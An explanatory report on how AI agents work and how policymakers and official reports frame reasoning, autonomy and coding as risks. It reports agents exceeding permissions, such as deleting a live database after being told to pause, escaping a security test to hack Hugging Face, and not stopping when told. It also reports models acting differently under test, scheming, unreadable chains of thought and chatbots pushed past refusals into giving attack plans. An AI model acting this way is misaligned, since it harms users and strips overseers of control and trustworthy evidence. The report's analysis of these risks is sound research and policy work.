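# Multi-step reasoning, autonomy and code writing as cited risks of frontier AI: what policymakers claim and what the evidence shows

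## How an AI agent works and what the three abilities are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. Companies increasingly sell these models as part of AI agents, which can also run programs, edit files and use websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025, along with an increase in their autonomy. Lawmakers and official reports now name three abilities of these systems as dangers: reasoning through many steps, acting without human approval, and writing software. All three depend on both the model and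 the software around it.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model only takes text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. It can produce the words "open the file", but no file opens unless another program reads those words and opens it.

Engineers call that other program the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what text reaches the model, which tools the model may call, where records go, how the system recovers from failures and when a run stops. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the harness more narrowly, as a system for giving the model everything useful at each step and nothing misleading. The broader definition is more useful for questions of risk because it explicitly covers permissions and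 stopping rules. Product names tend to obscure the difference between the model and the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness and that Claude is the model inside it.

The model and the harness work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces text, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

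In Codex, the harness resends the full history on every pass, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, and Bolin notes that an agent might fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls for a single request. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may not survive the summary, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a separate file. A restriction that a user typed in the first message may therefore be missing from the text the model acts on two hundred steps later.

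### A failing test in five turns

Suppose a developer has a small calendar program and a set of automatic tests, which are short programs that check whether the calendar gives the right answers. One test fails, and she asks an agent to find out why. The run might go as follows, modeled on a worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, where a turn is one pass through the loop.

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and sends back the output: the test expected February 2000 to have 29 days, and the program returned 28.
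2. The model requests the file with the calendar code. The text comes back, and it shows that the code gets its leap years from a function in another file.
3. The model requests that file too. The function counts a year as a leap year if 4 divides it and 100 does not. The real calendar has a further exception, because years that 400 divides, such as 2000, are leap years after all.
4. The model writes a three-line script that tries the function on 1900, 2000 and 2004. The harness runs it, and only 2000 comes out wrong.
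5. The model writes an explanation for the developer and requests no tool, so the loop ends.

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. A different fault would have produced different output at the first turn, and the model would then have made different requests.

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps, each depending on earlier ones. Here the agent goes from a wrong number to the calendar code, then to the leap-year rule, and then to a guess about which years the rule gets wrong, which it tests with the script. Some of this reasoning appears in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers or acts.

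A long-horizon task needs many dependent actions, usually hours or more of a skilled person's work. The calendar fault is not one, because a competent programmer would find it in minutes. Human working time measures a task's length better than a count of tool calls, since a harness can run many trivial calls quickly.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving them. It varies with the system's settings. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode asks before it edits files or runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), so the developer would have had to approve the test run and the script. In auto mode, a second automated system called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking her. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode when a user opens them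 in a terminal. The same model could take the same five turns in either mode.

Some definitions of an AI agent require autonomy. Casper and Mindermann define an agent as an AI that plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* requires only one or more model calls plus interaction with the outside world. The looser definition is more useful for judging risk because it leaves the amount of human approval to be assessed separately for each product and user.

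Code generation is the ability to write working software from a description or a goal. The only code in the example is the three-line script.

### How the abilities come apart

A model with no tools can reason through a hard proof without affecting anything except its reader. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats this as the limiting case of an agent, one that calls the model once, returns an answer and takes no external action. A ten-line script that deletes old backups every night can run unattended for years without any reasoning. Code completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, write software with almost no autonomy, because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

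Changing a model's set-up can also make it more autonomous without making it cleverer. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a command that starts an agent every five minutes to check on a proposed code change, address reviewers' comments and fix failing tests. The command keeps running until the work is complete or somebody cancels it.

The autonomy that worries lawmakers requires some reasoning ability, because an agent that gets stuck at the second turn can do little with permission to act alone. The three abilities are distinct, but each increases the effect of the others, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the combination.

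Code can be an agent's product or its means of acting. Bolin observes that the main output of a software agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. If the developer had asked for a repair, the product would have been a corrected leap-year function. The agent wrote the script in the fourth turn to find something out, and it can also use code to do almost anything else a computer can do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. A model that writes good commands can therefore search a disk, install a program or contact another machine, whether or not anyone wanted software from it. Better coding thus tends to widen the range of an agent's actions, and readers can learn little from the label "coding assistant" about what such a system can reach.

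### Capability, propensity and permission

"The agent can delete a database" might mean that it has the skill to do so, that it is liable to do so, or that nothing prevents it from doing so. Arguments about risk go wrong when people switch between these meanings.

Capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that says a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". By this definition, a system may have an ability without displaying it on a given occasion.

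Propensity is what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. For a capability they use a standard formula from the theory of testing,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. When θ equals b the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. A propensity behaves differently, since too much or too little of it can spoil the result. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

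P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the tendency, l and u mark the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a system with a liking for red that must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to produce the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. The system can count perfectly well in both cases.

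The team then pushed models from six families towards one end or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion and the red-or-blue preference, and tested them on questions easy enough that limited ability would not affect the results. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the researchers had held back, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is good evidence that propensities can be measured, but weaker evidence about harmful conduct, because the tendencies were mostly innocuous and the researchers had induced them.

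Permission is what a system is allowed and equipped to do. It includes both the authority a person has granted and the access the software provides, and a system can have one without the other. *ARC* (2026), a paper on the governance of robots, points out that permission depends on the situation, so a machine that can give out medicine does not necessarily have authority to do so in a clinic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the means of action that people give a system, such as internet access, and "permissions" for the limits they place on those means. Similarly, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, which include access to tools, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

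An AI agent can still have access to a system after its user has withdrawn permission to change it. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. This was an unauthorised action, meaning one that the developer or user had not permitted. It required little skill, because a single command can delete a database. The platform later separated the databases that developers experiment on from the ones that customers depend on, which limits the damage however the model tends to behave.

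Technical limits also have gaps. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex (a restricted area that confines what a program can touch) covers the built-in command tool but not tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic says that when the harness denies a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Which it does depends on its propensity, and the denial fails if the different approach produces the forbidden result anyway.

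### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about agents rest mainly on benchmarks, data from real use, incidents and developers' own reports.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Because different models do the same work, benchmarks are the best evidence of what models can do and how that changes over time. If a model completes a task, we know it can do that task in that harness. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a better harness or clearer instructions. Casper and Mindermann judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They also report consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what agents do reliably in real work. Propensity is harder still to test, because a model can behave well only while it is being tested. Some models now show signs of recognising a test and behave differently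 when they do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and goals match what people intend.

Records of real use avoid the artificial setting. Logs and surveys can show which tasks people hand over and how often they step in, and field studies can show whether the work gets done faster or better. They cannot show abilities that nobody uses, and users choose tasks they expect to go well. Surveys also give less detail than logs. The World Internet Conference cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but that figure does not distinguish staff using AI to edit emails from agents managing the accounts.

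One well-documented incident proves, as no benchmark can, that a given kind of harm can happen with real permissions and real victims. It does not show how often the harm happens, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access to a live database in July 2025 and did not damage it. Near misses mostly go unrecorded. Of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The cause of an incident is also open to dispute, since the same event may reflect a badly behaved model, careless permissions or an ambiguous request.

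Developers know the most about their models because they can test them before release, remove their safeguards, and read internal logs that outsiders never get. But they also choose what to publish, and they may gain from making a product look powerful as well as from making it look safe. Even tests done in good faith can miss problems. Casper and Mindermann cite an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. A company's claim deserves more weight when it goes against the company's own interest, and a figure that outsiders have reproduced deserves more weight still.

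## What lawmakers and official reports call dangerous

On 4 December 2026 Ali Swenson wrote in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* that two years earlier people knew AI best for simple jobs such as looking up information and making images. She credited today's frontier models with all three abilities, writing that they are "independently and expertly solving complex, multistep problems and writing their own internal code". She added that they have also "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks", which raises concerns that AI could one day escape human control altogether.

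This summary comes from the reporter, Swenson, who does not attribute it to any lawmaker or study. The politicians in the article talk about other things. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, doubts that technology companies can police themselves.

The phrase "internal code" is also unclear. A model's behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers that its developer sets during training, and writing a program does not by itself change those numbers. The phrase probably means that models now write much of the software inside the companies that build them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, told the Senate in September that at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "almost all the code is written by AIs" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If that is what AP meant, the worry is about AI research automation,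 the use of AI systems to develop later ones. The article does not suggest that models rewrite themselves while they run.

Few politicians list abilities in this way. Most describe something an agent has done, or a disaster they expect, without saying which ability is responsible.

### From coding tools to rogue agents

The closest official match to AP's list came six months earlier, at a House hearing on cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the hearing's subject as frontier models, agentic AI systems and AI coding tools, which can strengthen American defences but also help attackers. This list names types of product and does not include multi-step reasoning as a separate item. In *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat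 cited announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI that their latest models could find and exploit security flaws, and said such models create "new risks and opportunities for cyber defenders".

The law firm Pillsbury reports that speakers repeatedly distinguished ordinary chatbots from agents that can use tools and act across networks with little oversight. One AI company's chief executive worried that agents increasingly write the software businesses depend on, and do so faster than people can review it. An unnoticed mistake in that software could do harm even if there were no attacker and no agent broke a rule.

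In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". The bill would let federal officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk, Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The Department of Homeland Security could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition doesn't depend on the model's skill, so an unskilled agent with too much access might meet it as easily as a very capable one.

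An article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office distinguishes OpenAI's case from Anthropic's by how the models got internet access. OpenAI's agents got it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which took skill. Anthropic's Claude models also broke into three outside companies during tests, but they had internet access because an outside vendor had mistakenly provided it.

On 10 August House Democrats sent a letter with 29 signatures to OpenAI and one with 22 to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded the controls meant to contain them. They asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own breaches, and they called for hearings. Their questions are almost entirely about supervision, and a company could answer all of them without revealing how well its models reason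 or write code.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The senators stated their views most fully on 30 September, at a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired it, had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, he called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue. The letter, which Axios first obtained (*Scoop*, 2026), also cites three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

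At the hearing, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and he mocked executives for "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He described more ordinary harms that might happen, in which agents crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank so that people cannot get their money. The bill he promised would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crime but had not built reasonable safeguards.

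Democrats on the panel were more interested in mandatory rules. Andy Kim of New Jersey argued that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments. He also said that policymakers do not know how many agent incidents occur, because companies may never disclose many of them (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted another bill, which Hawley wrote and Blumenthal co-sponsored. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), these could include loss of control, a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Testing for all of these would require measuring much more than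 an agent's capabilities.

Senators disagreed about how to weigh competition with China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, praised AI's uses in policing and the military and opposed a pause that China would not match. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government would tolerate rogue AI agents either.

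Gallego also asked the question that came closest to multi-step reasoning, which was how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," replied Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research. He explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn was concerned about relying on the chain of thought to supervise models. Reasoning is easier to check in plain English than in a private shorthand, and Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical solution.

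The witnesses made more specific claims about AI's abilities than the senators did. Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. He told the panel that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. He said agents also act so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. No one else at the hearing linked the length of a task to the loss of oversight as clearly.

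Hobbhahn said that researchers already see "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal. He expected that frontier companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the whole research process would be automated by the end of 2028. Managers would then become something like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations of what their AI workforce was doing. Both men lead organisations that work on AI risk, and their claims about automated research are forecasts. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos said that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial control systems, though it is not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them.

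Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said autonomy also creates a legal problem. Criminal laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human beings. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, which holds a party liable for harm without proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

### Software flaws, a ban and the White House

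Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has emphasised different dangers at different times. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, she went straight from OpenAI's escaped agents to the claim that AI can design viruses and toxins, a separate danger that depends more on scientific knowledge than on any of the three abilities. Her later letter with the Republican Mike Rounds, dated 18 November, focused on software. "AI is rapidly increasing the ability to discover and exploit weaknesses in software," they wrote, adding that the country's defences were not keeping pace. They cited flaws that AI had found in the programming language PHP, along with several recent incidents, and asked for better defensive tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. Their letter links the ability to work with code to a harm already under way more directly than the other statements do.

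In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed pausing "advanced" AI development and banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Casar argued that existing models were "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", as Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports. In December, Sanders told the Senate that AI should be treated as a national emergency, citing knowledgeable people who say the technology is beyond control. He therefore relies mainly on expert opinion and uses the Hugging Face breach as an illustration. The breach shows that a company temporarily lost control of particular agents. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could control a system smarter than people, because no such system was involved.

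President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development or regulate it more heavily. According to AP, he sees the industry as critical to global competition and as a driver of the American stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing". On 29 September the White House announced that technology executives had signed an accord on internal controls and audits, which Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound. AP reports that a legislative framework the White House issued in March aims to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, but lists no aim concerning agents that act on their own.

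In June, however, Trump signed an executive order directing three departments to develop a classified process for measuring what AI can do in cyberattack and defence, according to the chairman's opening statement in a hearing transcript from Tech Policy Press. An official who supports that order can agree with Cantwell and Rounds about software flaws and still oppose Sanders's ban.

### What the official reports add

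In 2023 the British government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the first international summit on AI safety. It is not a statement of policy. In it, code writing is an existing ability, while multi-step reasoning and autonomy are mostly forecasts. Models could already write long stretches of working code from plain instructions, including whole new apps, but they were less reliable when a job needed long-term planning or many steps. The paper says that agents "struggle to perform most tasks", often get stuck in loops and cannot correct themselves. *Frontier AI* suggests that advanced general-purpose agents might arrive in the not too distant future, but notes that experts disagreed about the timing.

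The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how often they complete software tasks that take a person at least an hour. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. The institute also tests whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, which it would probably need to do to survive an attempt to shut it down. Success on simplified versions of this task rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

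The researchers found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, so the 60% figure should not be read as a measure of propensity. But the report covers only models released up to October 2025. It predates the breaches of 2026 and doesn't show how newer agents tend to behave. The institute also warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It uses "autonomy" to mean the length and complexity of the work a system can finish without help. This is a capability, so a system with a high score might still have to ask a person before every command.

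*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) belongs to a series commissioned by the governments at the 2023 summit. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The writers had full discretion over the content, so the report is a scientific synthesis that no government has to agree with. The World Internet Conference cites the report's finding that models can help at several stages of a cyberattack. The conference also says the report sorts risks mainly into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. A criminal who uses a model to write malware belongs under malicious use, and an agent that breaks into a company unasked belongs under malfunctions. Both cases could involve the same coding skill, but they would need different remedies.

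The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026, which leaves out military uses, goes furthest in separating harms that have already occurred from harms that might. It puts crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems among those that have occurred. The evidence on agents is mixed. On practice networks with no active defenders, models given explicit instructions and network access have carried out multi-step attacks by themselves, but they cannot yet complete a whole attack alone against well-defended targets. Some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a person told them to, both in tests on long tasks and in simulated tool-use settings such as operating systems and databases.

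The writers are more cautious about catastrophe. They say the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion, and that the likelihood and triggering conditions remain uncertain. They also report that media accounts of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. This count gives only limited support for alarm about agents, because it includes deepfake fraud, false content and disputes over automated decisions. The writers acknowledge that changes in press coverage can also affect the total.

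### How the law describes the danger

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. They include operating autonomously, planning over long horizons, attacking computer systems, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Autonomy and multi-step reasoning therefore appear almost by name. Writing software has no entry of its own, although several of the listed capabilities depend on it. The Code treats these capabilities as possible sources of risk, so a developer can find that its model has one of them and still conclude, after assessment, that the risk is acceptable.

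California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

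The California definition thus includes autonomy, while reasoning and coding matter only through what they make possible. The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach alarmed senators, but nothing they heard about it came near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### Which harms are present

At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, but within 12 hours they had all produced information on targets, equipment and methods, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI objected that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT. The finding is serious, but it concerns harmful information and weak safeguards, which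 are at the edge of this report's subject. The chatbots did not need to act or write software, and a person would still have had to carry out the plan. Hassan concluded that a major AI-assisted attack is a question of "when – not if". She may be right, but her conclusion has little bearing on the risk of rogue agents.

The table sorts the main claims by what each speaker or document calls dangerous.

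| Document or speaker | Ability named | Harm feared | Evidence offered | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, December 2026 | Solving multi-step problems independently; writing "internal code" | Cyberattacks; AI beyond human control | Reporter's summary of recent events | Attacks present, loss of control future |
| House hearing, June 2026 | Agents, coding tools, finding software flaws | More sophisticated attacks; unreviewed code | Companies' announcements; witnesses | Present and growing |
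| House Democrats' letters, August 2026 | Evading controls | Break-ins at other companies | Companies' disclosures | Present |
| Hawley, September 2026 | Acting without human control | Hospitals or banks shut down | The Hugging Face breach | Breach present, shutdowns hypothetical |
| Painter, September 2026 | Completing tasks that take experts days | Agents too fast and numerous to supervise closely | METR's work with AI companies | Present |
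| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Writing code; automating AI research | People losing track of AI development | Use of AI at leading companies; his own forecast | Coding present, the rest future |
| Cantwell and Rounds, November 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Attacks on infrastructure, banks and common software | Flaws in PHP; recent incidents | Present |
| Sanders, September and December 2026 | Superintelligence | Disaster from uncontrollable AI | Expert warnings; the Hugging Face breach | Future |
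| UK AI Security Institute | Long software and cyber tasks; self-replication | Misuse; evasion of human control | Tests of more than 30 systems | Abilities present, spontaneous evasion not observed |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Helping at several stages of an attack | Malicious use | Synthesis of research | Present |
| World Internet Conference, November 2026 | Long tasks, cyberattack, getting round safeguards | Crime and system failures; catastrophe | Tests, media reports, expert opinion | Crime and failures present, catastrophe uncertain |
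| EU Code of Practice | Autonomy, long-horizon planning, cyberattack, automating AI research | Systemic risks | None, as a set of duties | Possible risks to assess |
| California's SB 53 | Serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight; escaping control | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | None, as a legal definition | Future |
| GAO test, 2026 | None of the three | Terrorist attacks | Covert test of four chatbots | Weak safeguards present, attack future |

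Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "present". Painter uses it to mean that agents can now do days of work, and the House Democrats use it to mean that agents have broken into real companies. Neither claim implies that hospitals are failing or that people are about to lose control of AI permanently. The best-supported present harms are unauthorised access to computer systems and the use of AI by human attackers. All of these documents, including those that treat permanent loss of control most seriously, present it as a forecast.

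A risk can also move quickly from one group to another. In September Hawley's bank example was hypothetical, but by November Cantwell and Rounds were citing a case in which rogue AI had disrupted banking services. Disruption at a bank does not prove that a rogue agent caused it, however. In the week of their letter, outages halted US air travel and interfered with some services at JPMorgan Chase, and the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems.

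## Multi-step reasoning

Much of the best evidence on multi-step reasoning comes from mathematics, where outsiders can check an answer. About five years ago, OpenAI researchers gave simple word problems to a model and to children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, which delighted the researchers, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In October 2026, OpenAI published what it presented as progress on hundreds of open research problems.

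### How models learn to work in steps

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. A hard problem may need more computation than one token allows. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, gets round this limit because each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next token. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68. It then only has to add 340 and 68.

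Developers improve these chains through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program can quickly check whether the model succeeded. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like its successful attempts. Nobody has to write out the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an unusually clear case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This method raised its R1-Zero model's score on a hard American school competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model's chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking for longer ones.

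The program usually checks only the answer, so a muddled chain of reasoning that happens to end correctly gets the same reward as a sound one. The method also works best on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, unlike writing a five-year business plan. Mint gives this as one reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computation when it answers. The model can write for longer, or try several times and take the most common answer. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's competition score to 86.7% by taking a majority vote over 64 attempts.

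In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize and asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the company used about ten thousand agents, which took 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. The essay cites an estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for this. The result is much better evidence of what a company can do with a very large budget than of what a model does in an ordinary session.

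### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

P = p^n.

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% more than doubles the chance of completing a hundred-step task, from 37% to 90%.

Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the system catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the success rate per step becomes

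p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects 90% of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%. The chance of finishing a task falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99%, and after about 693 at 99.9%. A model can therefore look only slightly better than its predecessor on short questions and be far better at long tasks.

In practice, the steps of a task are not independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models made more mistakes when the preceding text already contained their own mistakes. Models trained to reason at length largely avoided this problem.

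Differences between tasks, however, raise the completion rate. Suppose a system never errs on half its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half. Its average per-step success rate is still 99%, but it completes 57% of hundred-step tasks, compared with 37% if the rate were 99% on every task.

The repair rate also depends on how errors are found and whether they can be undone. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it again when checking its own work, so repairing nine errors in ten is more plausible when an external check, such as a test that runs the code, finds them. Some errors cannot be repaired without a backup, such as an agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025. The formula helps show why reliability matters so much, but it is poor at predicting what a particular system will do.

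### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned whether such models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves.

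The team compared reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, with similar models that do not. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty ones, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also wrote less, although they had room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The team took these results as evidence of basic limits on the models' general reasoning ability.

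Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He argued that writing out all 32,767 moves needed for a stack of 15 disks would exceed the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers had counted them as failures. Lawsen's reply also contained errors, and he later said he had meant it as a joke.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran two of the puzzles. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models easily solved very large ones. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. Apple's team had therefore found a real weakness, though a narrower one than it claimed.

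Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small model, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by vote. Their prompt included the rule for choosing moves, so the model did not have to discover a method. They showed that outside checks can almost eliminate compounding error on a task that divides neatly into steps.

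Newer models do better on some such puzzles even without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 70% of a set of Tower of London puzzles, which are similar to the Tower of Hanoi, without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 37%. Astra solved only 15% of a set of KenKen number puzzles under the same conditions, so its skill is still very uneven. Judging the risk doesn't require deciding whether "reasoning" is the right word for this, because an attack that succeeds after fifty dependent steps does the same damage either way.

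### FrontierMath and its change of problems

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. A model can run short programs while it works on a problem, and it submits an answer that a computer can mark.

QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score when FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5% of the original 50 problems. GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

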